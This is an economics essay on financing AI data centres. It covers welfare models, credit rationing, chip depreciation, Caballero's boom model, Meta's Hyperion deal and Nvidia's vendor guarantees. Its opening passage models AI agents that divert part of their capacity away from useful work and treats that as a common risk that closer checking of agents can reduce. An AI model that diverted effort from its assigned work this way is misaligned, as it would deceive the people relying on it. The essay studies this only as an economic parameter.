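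Adding a second industry can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose agents divert 61% of their capacity in an industry that makes software, but only 0.25% in one that makes devices. Giving device makers more computing capacity increases the supply of devices, which makes software scarcer relative to devices and more expensive. Useful work in software then becomes more profitable, so its agents divert less, and total diversion falls. In this example, welfare rises when device makers get more capacity but falls when software makers do. Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of the agents' rewards, and expanding the device industry raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, total diversion did not fall, but the benefit of the extra production outweighed the added risk.

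A tax on all computing capacity would still raise welfare in all 27 cases, because the gain from cutting capacity in software outweighs the loss from cutting it in devices. There is no case for expanding the device industry if buyers can easily substitute devices for software, because the price of software then rises little when devices become plentiful.

Pinter's result doesn't contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, because each study includes an effect the other omits. In Pinter's one-industry economy, private and social returns would be equal if owners could stop all diversion, so the model contains no unpaid user surplus that could justify more investment. Zhang and colleagues include that surplus but no harm to third parties. Whether the two effects together lead to too much or too little investment depends on their sizes, which can't be compared using either study.

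The size of Pinter's effect is very uncertain. To choose realistic values for his model, he asked four language models to assess a hypothetical population of software companies. Their central answers implied little diversion and almost no feedback from the common risk, but their adverse scenarios implied much larger losses. This method makes his assumptions explicit but can't replace data on how often agents misbehave. His model also suggests a remedy other than building less, because welfare would rise if companies moved a little of their spending from computing capacity to checking their agents' work.

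### What decides the sign

Zhang and colleagues estimate that for every 100 in value a developer gains from an improvement, society gains another 17. Developers would therefore be investing too much only if the harm to third parties exceeded 17. Where electricity generation is polluting, harm from emissions could offset much of that 17, but probably not all of it.

A very small increase in the probability of catastrophe could cancel the net benefit of a data centre. A fully equipped gigawatt of capacity costs $53 billion. If it raised the chance of a $30 trillion loss, about a year of American output, by one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $3 billion. That is 6% of the gigawatt's cost and more than the net benefit of the first data centre in the example. If the increase were one in a thousand, the expected harm would be 57% of the cost, and hardly any project near break-even would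 be worth building. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and they surely differ between a gigawatt that trains a new frontier model and one that runs an old model for customer service.

For ordinary data centres, the most important unknown is how full other centres will be when a new one opens, because that determines whether the new centre's customers are new or come from a rival. This will become clearer as the capacity now under construction opens. The benefit to later innovators may be larger than anything Zhang and colleagues measured, but no one has estimated how much of it depends on an additional gigawatt.

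Until about 2028, these magnitudes matter less for finance than they seem to, because the supply of chips and powered sites is almost fixed. An extra builder mostly serves customers whom someone else would have served with the same chips, so the social gain is close to zero, no matter how much users would benefit from more total capacity.

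## How investors can misjudge risk or fail to coordinate

Lenders can finance too few data centres or too many, and there are credible theories of both mistakes. A data centre that would earn back its cost may find no lender, because lenders can't tell that it is a good project or expect to recover little if it fails. It may also need a power plant that nobody will build until the data centre exists. Yet in December 2025 many people feared that lenders would finance almost anything. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) reported that one developer had asked to borrow 150% of its construction costs.

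### When lenders cannot tell good projects from bad

Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss published the standard theory of credit rationing in 1981. It assumes that a borrower knows more about its project than the lender does and can walk away if the project fails. Raising the interest rate then drives off the owners of safe projects, who expect to repay in full, and tempts the remaining borrowers to take bigger risks.

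Suppose ten developers each want to borrow 100 for a year. Eight have sound projects that will return 116. The other two have gambles with a 70% chance of returning 140 and a 30% chance of returning nothing. At 16% interest, all ten apply, and the lender gets back an average of 109 per loan. At 17%, the eight sound developers drop out because they would owe more than they earn. The two gamblers stay, but even at 40% interest they repay only 98 on average. The lender therefore never charges more than 16%, however many developers want to borrow.

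If savers would supply more money only for a return of 111, the lender can't pay them out of 109. Sound projects worth 116 then get no loans, although nobody has made a mistake. But government lending would add little if the government can't tell the projects apart either. A project picked at random returns 112.4 on average, only 1.4 more than savers require, and the government would lose 2 on each loan.

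Hidden information can also cause too much lending, as David de Meza and David Webb showed in 1987. In their model, all successful projects earn the same, but some are more likely to succeed than others. Lenders can't tell which, so they charge everyone the same rate. Safer borrowers therefore cover the losses on riskier ones, and some projects that aren't worth their cost get funded.

Both theories assume that borrowers know something lenders don't, but much of the risk in AI is uncertain to both. Nobody knows what computing capacity will rent for in 2029, and a developer's guess may be no better than a bank's. This shared uncertainty makes loans more expensive, but it doesn't drive away good borrowers more than bad ones. Hidden information matters more for individual sites. Gete and Mercader (2026), in *Datacenter Mortgages and the Originate-to-Distribute Model*, point out that a data centre's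 value depends on its power supply, cooling, network links and tenant contracts, which outside investors can't easily check.

Lenders can also make borrowers reveal what they know. If each developer in the example had to pledge other assets worth 60, a gambler would expect to lose 18 on the pledge and make only 17 in profit, and so would withdraw. The pledge would cost a sound developer nothing. Citigroup lent to Nebius in October on this kind of condition. Rationing should therefore mainly affect companies with little to pledge.

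### Chips as collateral

A neocloud's main asset is its chips, and people disagree about how long they last. Between 2020 and 2024, large technology companies lengthened the useful lives of servers in their accounts, according to the National Law Review. In early 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some servers from six years to five. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that technology was developing faster. Meta instead raised its estimate to 5.5 years in the same period, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion, or nearly 4% of its estimated pre-tax profit for the year. The financial writer Friedman concludes that useful life is a management choice rather than an engineering fact.

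The investor Michael Burry argues that cloud companies should depreciate their AI chips over two to three years, which would lower their reported profits by more than $176 billion over several years. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips last that long in practice. Fortune (2025) quotes an estimate of only one or two years, based on Nvidia's shift to releasing new chips every year.

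Some of these people mean different things by a chip's useful life. Fortune (2026) reports a definition under which a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. But an owner who has already bought the chip will keep running it as long as the rent exceeds the running costs. Electricity is only about 5% of the revenue that a new megawatt of capacity needs, so a chip can stay in use long after it has stopped being a good investment. The 2020 chips still rented out in 2026 show that a long working life is possible, at least while capacity is scarce, but not that a chip bought today will earn back its purchase price.

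A lender also cares about how the chips' resale value compares with the outstanding debt. Suppose a neocloud borrows 80 against chips that cost 100 and repays the loan in five equal yearly installments.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips' value if they lose 25% a year | Chips' value if they lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 13 |

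Wachter and Wachter (2026) use the 25% rate for AI equipment in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. At that rate the chips always cover the loan. At 40% they don't cover it at the end of any of the four years, and a cautious lender would lend only 54. If the neocloud repaid over three years instead of five, the lender could safely lend 90. Shortening loans is therefore a better response to fast ageing than shrinking them, provided that early rents are high enough to repay 30 a year plus interest.

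It is harder for lenders to protect against chips losing value just when borrowers default. A neocloud is most likely to stop paying when chip rents collapse, and its lenders would then be selling chips at the same time as other lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans on AI hardware with aircraft leasing but finds the comparison imperfect, because chips have shorter economic lives and depend more on how one technology develops. A lender who charges for this risk is judging it correctly. If anything, the market failure here is too much lending, because each forced sale would lower the value of other lenders' collateral, which no single lender takes into account.

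### Hedging the price of computing

An airline can protect itself against expensive fuel by buying futures, contracts that fix a price in advance. The owner of a data centre worries about prices falling, so it would want to sell its computing in advance. Suppose it sold a year of H100 time at $2.50 an hour and the market rent averaged $1.50. The contract would pay it $8,760 per chip, bringing its income back to $2.50 an hour. AI labs lose money when rents rise, so they would be natural buyers.

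Few such contracts exist. Ornn and others publish the rent indices that futures need for settlement, but measures of the same rent can differ widely, as they did for the H100 in October. An H100 contract would also give owners of newer chips only rough protection, because rents on two generations can move differently. Lenders need protection for three to five years, but trading in a new futures market tends to concentrate in contracts that settle within a few months.

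A long lease at a fixed price protects the owner of computing capacity much as a futures contract would, though the owner is exposed if the tenant defaults. Futures would therefore help most at neoclouds that rent out capacity for only months at a time, and those companies also pay the highest interest. Builders of power plants and chip factories could also use a traded price for 2029 capacity to see what customers expect to pay, which they now have to infer from announcements and orders.

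### Investments that wait for one another

Power plants, buildings and chips are worth little without one another, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a developer can build a power plant for a new site and a cloud company can order the chips for that site. In the table, the developer's profit comes first and the cloud company's second.

| | Cloud company orders chips | Cloud company waits |
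|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | 4, 6 | −5, 0 |
| Developer waits | 0, −12 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. Both companies invest and gain 10 together if each expects the other to invest, but if each expects the other to wait, both wait, even if they know that investing together would be profitable. The developer builds only if it thinks the cloud company is at least 56% likely to order chips, and the cloud company orders only if it thinks the developer is at least 67% likely to build.

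Economists have long used this idea to explain why some countries fail to industrialise. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan proposed in 1943 that such countries need a "big push" of investment in many industries at once.

In the game, a third party could bring about the better outcome by guaranteeing the developer slightly more than 5 if the cloud company waited. The developer would then build regardless, the cloud company would order its chips, and the guarantor would pay nothing. But if the cloud company had no customers for the capacity, it would wait anyway, and the guarantor would have paid for a useless power plant.

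The main objection is that two companies can sign a contract. A hyperscaler hardly faces the problem if it owns the site and the chips and pays a utility to build the plant, as Meta does with Entergy. Chips can also go to another site if the first is late. If that cut the cloud company's loss from 12 to 2, it would order the chips once it thought the plant was 25% likely to be ready.

Contracts work less well over long periods. A gas plant can run for decades, but AI customers commit for five years at most, so the developer has to guess what happens afterwards, much as chip makers do. Even so, developers in 2026 had requested far more power in Texas than the grid could supply and were reserving turbines for 2031. That looks more like competition for scarce inputs than a failure to coordinate, in which investors would wait for others to move first.

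### How a mistaken boom could leave a better economy

In the game, investors who trust one another can reach the better outcome. Caballero (2026) models a harder case in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, in which investors with correct forecasts would stay in an economy with little capital, and only a mistake could move them out of it.

In the model, AI capital does tasks that workers used to do, so the income from those tasks goes to the owners of capital. Workers save nothing, while owners save more as they get richer. Owners therefore accept a lower return for holding capital as it accumulates, and the long-run interest rate falls.

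An amount of capital *K* can last only if each unit pays enough to cover wear and interest:

*d*(*K*) = *q*[*δ* + *ρ*/(1 + *θqK*)]

Here *d* is the yearly payout, *q* is the price of capital at which investment just replaces what wears out, and *δ* is the depreciation rate. *ρ* is the interest rate owners would require if they had no wealth, and *θ* measures how strongly they want to accumulate wealth. The payout normally falls as capital grows, but it stays level while AI is still taking over new tasks, because AI labour and ordinary capital grow in proportion. The payout that owners require keeps falling during this period, so it can drop below the actual payout.

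Caballero's own figures are illustrative. The table applies his equations with simple values: a price of 1, 10% for both *δ* and *ρ*, and 0.1 for *θ*. In this example, AI takes over tasks as capital grows from 10 to 30.

| Capital | Payout | Payout needed | What capital does when investors forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.2% | 15.6% | grows |
| 12 | 14.0% | 14.5% | shrinks |
| 20 | 14.0% | 13.3% | grows |
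| 50 | 10.9% | 11.7% | shrinks |

Capital settles at either about 8.7 or about 42.5, with a threshold of 15 between them. The interest rate is 1.9% in the high state and 5.3% in the low state. Wages are 26% higher in the high state, but workers' share of output is 40% instead of 67%.

An economy that starts at 8.7 stays there if investors price capital correctly. To make it grow, they would have to pay more than capital is worth at the payouts available below 15. Now suppose they overestimate the return on AI. They bid up the price of capital, which speeds up investment and also raises the interest rate for a time. When actual returns disappoint, their extra optimism fades according to

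*xₜ* = *x₀*/(1 + *h₀t*)

where *xₜ* is the excess return they believe in at time *t* and *h₀* is how fast they learn at first.

In the example, investors must overestimate the return by at least 2 percentage points. Once capital reaches 12.5, they need to overestimate it by only 1 point, and beyond 15 they need not overestimate it at all. If their optimism lasts until then, the price of capital later falls, but the capital remains and keeps growing. If it fades sooner, the price drops at once and capital shrinks back to 8.7. For instance, if investors overestimate the return by 4 points and that error halves in two years, capital will shrink back unless it has passed 10 by then.

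In either case the owners bear the cost. They consume less while they pay for the investment, and they earn less than they expected. Wages never fall below their starting level.

The model doesn't show that any particular boom is good. Two states exist only if AI can take over enough tasks and richer owners accept lower returns, and Caballero doesn't estimate either condition from data. With *θ* at zero, there would normally be just one state. His investors all share the same belief and don't borrow, so a failed boom causes no bankruptcies or banking crisis. He also assumes a technology that keeps wages from falling as capital grows. Owners and workers are better off in the high state, but he doesn't show that this gain outweighs what owners give up to reach it.

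Two booms can also look identical to the people in them and end differently only because investors learn faster in one. A government could in principle replace the mistaken 2 points with a subsidy of the same size. But it would have to know that the threshold existed and how far away it was, and nobody has established either.

### When markets fund too much

Caballero's boom begins with investors who expect too much, but their optimism might leave nothing useful behind. Such optimism can last because pessimists often can't bet against it. Wang and Chen cite classic models in which optimists set the price for this reason. The problem is probably worst for private AI labs, because investors can't easily sell their shares short.

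Callanan and Seligson's account of late 2025 includes several signs of careless finance. The developer that wanted to borrow 150% of its costs argued that the building would be worth far more once a tenant paid rent. Fermi, a start-up that had not yet developed a data centre, was briefly worth more than $19 billion on the stock market. Howard Marks of the investment firm Oaktree asked whether it was prudent to accept 30 years of technological uncertainty for about one percentage point more than US government bonds pay. These examples don't prove that the average loan was bad, and the first is only a request for a loan. But they are hard to reconcile with a shortage of money for good projects at the time.

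A lender that plans to sell a loan has less reason to check it. Gete and Mercader looked for this problem in loans on 550 American data centre properties. They scored banks on how likely they were to sell loans, giving higher scores to those with fewer loans and more trading assets on their balance sheets. Properties financed by high-scoring banks had about 3.4 times as much debt per square foot as other properties, and about twice as much when closely matched properties were compared. The difference came from loans to specialised data centre landlords, which have no other business to rely on.

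This is suggestive, but floor area is a poor measure of what a data centre is worth. A modern AI hall uses many times more power than an older building of the same size, and Gete and Mercader control for floor area and property taxes but not power capacity. Their estimates of property values also seem to leave out a lot, since one loan came to 369 times the estimated value of its collateral. Perhaps the banks that sell loans also finance the newest and most power-dense buildings. There is no record of defaults yet that could settle the matter.

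Owners can also pass on risk through securitisation, by selling bonds repaid from data centres' rents or loan payments. Morgan Stanley expects securitisation to supply about $150 billion of the $1.5 trillion that data centres need from outside investors, according to *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026), by the securitisation trade body SFA. American rules generally make the seller of such bonds keep 5% of the risk. *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations*, a memo from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the rule doesn't apply to data centres, but that sellers typically keep 30% or more. That gives sellers a strong reason to choose sound projects, as long as they continue to keep that much of the risk.

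Securitisation often divides the bonds into layers, and the safest layer can be riskier than it looks. Suppose that layer loses money only if two data centres both default, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are unrelated, but it may be close to 10% if both data centres depend on the same AI lab.

Layers of companies can also hide how much debt supports a project. Debt was about 90% of the value of Meta's Hyperion project, while Meta's own debt ratio was 25% by book value. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that is not on their balance sheets. Investors who look only at reported debt will underestimate what these companies owe. A careful lender can find the leases in the notes to the accounts, but will have more trouble finding out who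 holds the risk after it has been sold several times.

### What current investment implies about AI output

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be for current spending to make sense. They look at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced equipment losing 25% of its value a year, the companies had $620 billion of capital. They are expected to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts for the last two years.

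In the model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. Let *g* be the factor by which productivity rises. The companies first expand their capital to *g* times its old level and then replace what wears out for three more years, so

2,452 = 620 × [*g*(1 + 3 × 0.25) − (1 − 0.25)]

which gives a *g* of about 2.7. By the end of 2027 their AI sector would produce about $2.3 trillion a year, up from roughly $0.9 trillion before the boom. That sector includes ordinary cloud computing and much else that the five companies do, so the figure is not comparable with AI labs' revenue. Even so, an extra $1.4 trillion or so a year is a great deal to expect so soon.

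The calculation shows what managers must believe if they expect to break even, but Wachter and Wachter give three reasons those beliefs may be wrong. The companies may be caught up in a bubble, like the builders of fibre networks in the 1990s. They may have chosen the wrong technology, for example if larger models stop getting much better. Or each may be investing sensibly given what its rivals do, while together they build more than the market can use. To test the third possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranged from a factor of 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

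The true gain might also be larger than 2.7, because managers may be too cautious or a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. The five companies also don't include SpaceX or the neoclouds.

The method assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of equipment. Memory prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, so part of the recent spending paid for higher prices rather than more capacity, which makes the implied productivity gain smaller. Current investment is harder to justify if chips lose value quickly. Under the same formula, productivity would have to rise by a factor of 3.1 if equipment lost 40% of its value a year, and by a factor of 2.3 if it lost 17%.

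### Railways, electricity and fibre

Earlier booms show that investors can lose heavily on infrastructure that later proves useful. Van Nieuwerburgh compares those booms by average yearly investment as a share of American national output.

| Boom | Share of output | Who lost money | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% | Owners and lenders of bankrupt lines | A network that grew until 1916 |
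| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Shareholders in holding companies that failed in the 1930s | Power plants and lines |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Investors in companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing | Cables, many of them unused for years |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | Not yet known | Mainly buildings and power connections |

The fibre figure is an average. Wachter and Wachter put the fibre peak at about 1.5%, and AI investment at 1.2% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. Both AI figures are somewhat too high because they are the companies' worldwide spending divided by American output.

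In the depression that followed the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of US track were in receivership. The trains mostly kept running, and the network grew from 164,000 miles in 1890 to 254,000 in 1916. It had shrunk to about 93,000 miles by 2020, which Wachter and Wachter attribute to cars and motorways rather than to a mistake by the original builders. Samuel Insull's electricity companies collapsed in 1932 under layers of holding-company debt, but their power plants kept supplying customers. After the telecoms crash, ST Telemedia bought control of Global Crossing for only $250 million. New owners who had paid so little could offer cheap capacity, which helped later internet companies.

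These cases show that what investors paid for can survive a financial crash. They do little to defend the investors who lost their money, and they don't prove that the booms were worth the cost. Slower construction might have produced the same networks with less waste.

Chips weaken the comparison because new owners would have little time to use them. Fortune quotes a life of 40 to 45 years for rail tracks and steel mills. A fully equipped gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $53 billion, of which $40 billion is computing equipment. If the equipment loses 25% of its value a year and the building and power connection last twenty years, the whole investment would be worth about $19 billion after five years. A railway that cost the same and lasted forty years would still be worth about $46 billion at that point.

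Because chips have a short life, a glut of them would clear within a few years, whereas unused fibre kept prices low for much longer. But a short life also makes the good outcome in Caballero's model less likely. In that model, capital has to earn at least its depreciation, however low the interest rate falls. Equipment that loses 25% of its value a year must therefore earn at least 25% a year, and low interest rates help it far less than they help a building that loses 5%. If optimism faded, the buildings and grid connections would remain, but someone would have to pay for new chips within about five years.

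## Financing by technology companies and their suppliers

A company with enough money can build a data centre for its own use without having to convince a lender that tenants will come. Hyperscalers have paid for much of the build-out with their own money, and chip makers have begun to financially support customers who could not otherwise afford their chips. Four arguments from corporate finance favour leaving the build-out to these technology companies and suppliers, though conditions in 2026 have weakened some of the arguments.

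### Why the user may be the best investor

Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 why a company with spare cash can take on good projects that it would otherwise pass up. Managers know more about their business than investors do, so when a company sells shares, investors suspect that the managers think the shares are overpriced. Suppose a company's existing business is equally likely to be worth 300 or 100, and only its managers know which. It can build a data centre for 100 that will be worth 120. If it sold shares in both cases, investors would value the old shares at 220 on average and ask for 31% of the enlarged company in return for their 100. If the business is worth 300, the old shareholders would keep 69% of 420, or 289, which is less than the 300 they would have without the project. The managers would therefore forgo the project's gain of 20 unless the company already had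 100 in cash.

Spare cash is running out at several of the largest builders, and Alphabet and Meta have turned to selling shares, which in this theory is a last resort. The builders' inside knowledge is also narrower than it seems. A cloud company can see how heavily its chips are used and who has ordered more capacity, but its managers may know little more than a bank does about whether OpenAI will be able to pay its bills in 2029.

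Jeremy Stein added a second argument in 1997, that a company's headquarters can move money between projects, while a lender to one project can't. Suppose two sites could each use 100 in funding, but only 100 is available in total. Banks that lent to each site separately might give each 50. If headquarters knows that only one site will get its power on time, it can put all 100 into that site. This is an advantage when grid connections and transformers arrive late.

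Stein also found that headquarters ranks projects best when they are similar, because a mistaken forecast for the whole business affects them all without changing their ranking. Total investment can still be badly wrong, so a hyperscaler could be very good at choosing between sites and still build twice as many as it needs. Shareholders might normally restrain it, but Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote at Meta.

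The third argument comes from Oliver Williamson's work on why companies own some assets and rent others. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a building designed for one tenant, and the next-best tenant would pay only 60 for it. Once the building exists, the first tenant can threaten to leave and bargain the price down towards 60. A developer who foresees this hold-up won't build. The problem disappears if one company owns both the building and the chips that go into it.

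Hold-up by tenants is little threat while hardly any data-centre space is vacant, because another tenant would take the building at once. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, reports a view that developers with access to electricity now have more bargaining strength than hyperscalers. A glut of space would give tenants the stronger position again. Long contracts can also prevent hold-up without common ownership, as in Meta's deal with the utility Entergy.

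Finally, a data centre may raise its owner's profits in other businesses. A landlord wouldn't spend 100 on a data centre that brought in 95 in rent. A company that also earned 10 more from advertising, because its recommendations improved, would build it. But if that 10 came from a rival's advertising revenue, it would be business stealing, and society would gain nothing.

Together, the four arguments give a hyperscaler good reason to finance its own sites while its cash lasts, but weaker reason to finance anyone else's.

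### From cash to joint ventures

A company that has run short of cash, or wants to keep what it has, can choose between several kinds of outside finance.

| Form | Who borrows | What the lender relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | The technology company | All of the company's income |
| Lease | A developer, which lets the building to the company | Rent and the building |
| Joint venture | A special purpose vehicle with several owners | Rent, the building and often a guarantee |
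| Equipment loan | A neocloud or a special purpose vehicle | Chips and customers' contracts |

Bonds are the cheapest form of financing for a financially strong company, but they increase its reported debt. With a lease, a developer borrows instead. According to Cleary Gottlieb, hyperscalers often agree to pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as the rent, which leaves the landlord with a steady income. A landlord that supplies only the powered building also avoids the risk of ageing chips. Neoclouds have weaker credit, so their landlords seek a guarantee from a parent company or a hyperscaler. If construction runs late, however, the tenant may be able to cancel the lease, and the guarantee may never take effect.

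Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the industry will borrow about $800 billion through private credit, $200 billion through corporate debt and $150 billion through structured finance between 2025 and 2028. Debt would fund only 40% of the total investment, but its share varies by asset. Hyperscalers use their own money mainly for computing equipment, while outsiders lend mainly against buildings and power connections, where debt often reaches 70% to 80% of the value. This suits lenders because they lend against assets that last, but they also depend on a tenant that can afford to fill the building with chips.

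### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion data centre combines most of these forms. Meta was the sole owner until it sold 80% of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion at 6.58% in October 2025. Standard & Poor's rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own.

The total investment was about $30 billion for about 2 GW, or $15 billion per GW. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 billion per GW for a building and its power connection, so it probably excludes the chips. At $40 million per MW, the chips and other equipment would cost another $80 billion. On these figures, the largest financing of its kind covered just over a quarter of the cost of a working data centre of that size.

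The owners put in only about $3 billion of equity, so a 10% fall in the property's value would wipe them out. Lenders accepted this because Meta promised to lease the campus and guarantee a minimum value for it. They wanted 20 years of rent, but Meta didn't want to commit for that long, so the compromise was a series of five four-year leases from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The owners then offer that part for sale, and if it fetches less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference under a residual value guarantee.

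Suppose, for illustration, that the agreed minimum at the first renewal is $20 billion. If Meta no longer needs the campus but other companies do, the campus may sell for $22 billion, and Meta can leave without paying anything. If the whole industry has too much capacity, the campus may sell for only $12 billion, and Meta would have to pay the $8 billion difference to leave. The right to leave is therefore worth most when only Meta's plans have changed and least in a general glut. Beignet's lenders take little risk on demand for AI unless a glut also leaves Meta unable to pay.

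In return, Meta accepted at least one percentage point of extra interest, or $270 million a year. Most of the $5 billion total falls due many years from now. Discounted at 6.58%, the total was worth about $3.2 billion at the time of the borrowing, if Beignet repays none of the debt before 2049.

The arrangement gives Meta lower reported debt and the option to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the effect on the share price matters most, because investors value Meta like a software company rather than an owner of heavy infrastructure. Meta was worth well over $1 trillion, so a rise of a third of one per cent in its value would cover the extra interest. But this works only if investors give more weight to reported debt than to Meta's promises, which are public. Standard & Poor's also changed Meta's outlook to negative despite the arrangement.

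The joint venture also reduces the flexibility that Stein described. Meta can't move the money that bondholders lent for Hyperion to another site, even if that site gets power first.

### What the accounts leave out

Under American accounting rules, Meta's balance sheet includes neither the later leases nor the guarantee. Meta would have to pay rent if it stayed, or make up the shortfall if it left and the campus sold for less than the minimum. Van Nieuwerburgh objects to the omission because he considers one of these costs certain. Meta would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum, but his objection holds in the cases that would worry an investor.

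Much of the $660 billion in lease commitments that Moody's found missing from hyperscalers' balance sheets may be added later. A tenant records a lease when it gets the use of the building, so commitments to unfinished data centres will appear as they open. Oracle alone has $260 billion of leases that have not started. However, each of Hyperion's later leases will appear only if Meta renews, and the guarantee may not appear until Meta is about to pay it.

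Van Nieuwerburgh recommends fuller disclosure of renewal options and guarantees. This would cost little and help lenders judge how much a hyperscaler can still afford, but it wouldn't reduce the hyperscaler's commitments.

### Why a supplier may accept a risk that a bank refuses

Neoclouds and AI labs don't have balance sheets like Meta's to borrow against, but their suppliers do. *Vendor Financing* (1988), by Michael Brennan, Vojislav Maksimovic and Josef Zechner, explains why a seller with high margins might rationally lend to customers that banks turn away.

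Suppose a neocloud wants to borrow 100 to buy chips and has a 70% chance of repaying the loan. If it defaults, the lender recovers nothing. At 20% interest, a bank would expect to get back 84, so it refuses. A supplier that lends the neocloud 100 to buy its chips would also expect to get back 84, but if the chips cost 25 to make, it expects to gain 59. The supplier would expect a profit as long as the chance of repayment was above about 21%.

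Cheap credit also works as a hidden discount. A seller with market power would like to charge financially weak customers less, but an open price cut would lead strong customers to demand the same. A subsidised loan avoids this problem because strong customers can already borrow cheaply and have little use for it.

The supplier may also have practical advantages. If a customer fails, Nvidia can help find another user for the chips, and it knows much better than a bank who needs them. Nvidia argues that almost any AI company could take over a data centre equipped with its systems.

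The calculation assumes that the chips would otherwise go unsold, but in 2026 other customers would buy them. Nvidia's supply for 2027 may fall about $106 billion short of what customers want. If another buyer would pay 100 in cash, lending the same chips to a neocloud costs Nvidia 100 instead of 25, so Nvidia has no advantage over the bank. Supplier finance makes more sense for chips that customers will install from 2028, when the shortage should ease. Before then it adds little computing capacity, because it mostly changes who gets the chips.

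Nvidia also has a reason to want more customers, since the hyperscalers are designing their own chips. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 included $60.1 billion from hyperscalers' data centres and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the second group nearly tripled in a year, while revenue from hyperscalers rose by about 71%, based on the report's growth rates.

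### Nvidia's plan for $500 billion

Nvidia's partners in its August 2026 plan to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) describes a typical project as working much like the vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic, except that it would also secure a site with power. Ideally, the contract would require the customer to pay whether or not it used the capacity. When the contract ended, the vehicle would lease the equipment to someone else or sell it.

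That last step worries lenders most, because nobody can be sure what the equipment will be worth by then. Nvidia may therefore promise to cover part of any shortfall, up to 25% of a project. Each financial firm chooses its own projects and then asks Nvidia for support, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized*. Nvidia can refuse. If it gave the maximum on all $500 billion, it would have $125 billion at risk.

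The plan gives Nvidia a strong incentive to agree. A fully equipped gigawatt costs about $53 billion, so Nvidia's 25% share is at most $13 billion. Nvidia expects about $40 billion of revenue from each gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems and keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, or $30 billion. Even if the project failed and Nvidia paid the full $13 billion, it would be $17 billion better off than if it had not sold the chips. The lenders could lose most of their money on the same project. Nvidia's support is therefore poor evidence that a project is sound, and any discipline has to come from the investors who bear the other 75%.

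The partners began with memorandums of understanding, which don't commit anyone to provide money. In its results later that month, Nvidia described the platforms as "subject to definitive agreements". None of the six appears to have announced a final agreement since. Nvidia's announcements don't always lead quickly to contracts. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* that a $100 billion deal with OpenAI was still unsigned two months after it helped lift share prices.

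### The guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia did commit itself to one very large project, the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, a week after announcing the platforms. SB Energy is developing the campus at a former uranium plant and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) agreed to support the cost of land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW of computing equipment, with an option on another 3.75 GW, and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems.

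According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia guarantees defined parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments, plus a specified amount of the property's residual value, because OpenAI lacks the credit record that lenders want. The guarantee takes effect building by building between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

Nvidia had apparently considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion before reducing the figure to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio's (2026) *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The final cap was $105 billion, according to Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI’s Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee*, which cites Nvidia's securities filing.

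Nvidia's expected gross profit from one generation of equipment on the campus would cover even the largest payment the cap allows. Nvidia estimates that each generation would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, which at its current margin means $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit. But if OpenAI would have bought the same chips for another site, Nvidia has taken on the risk for little more than the exclusive right to supply this one.

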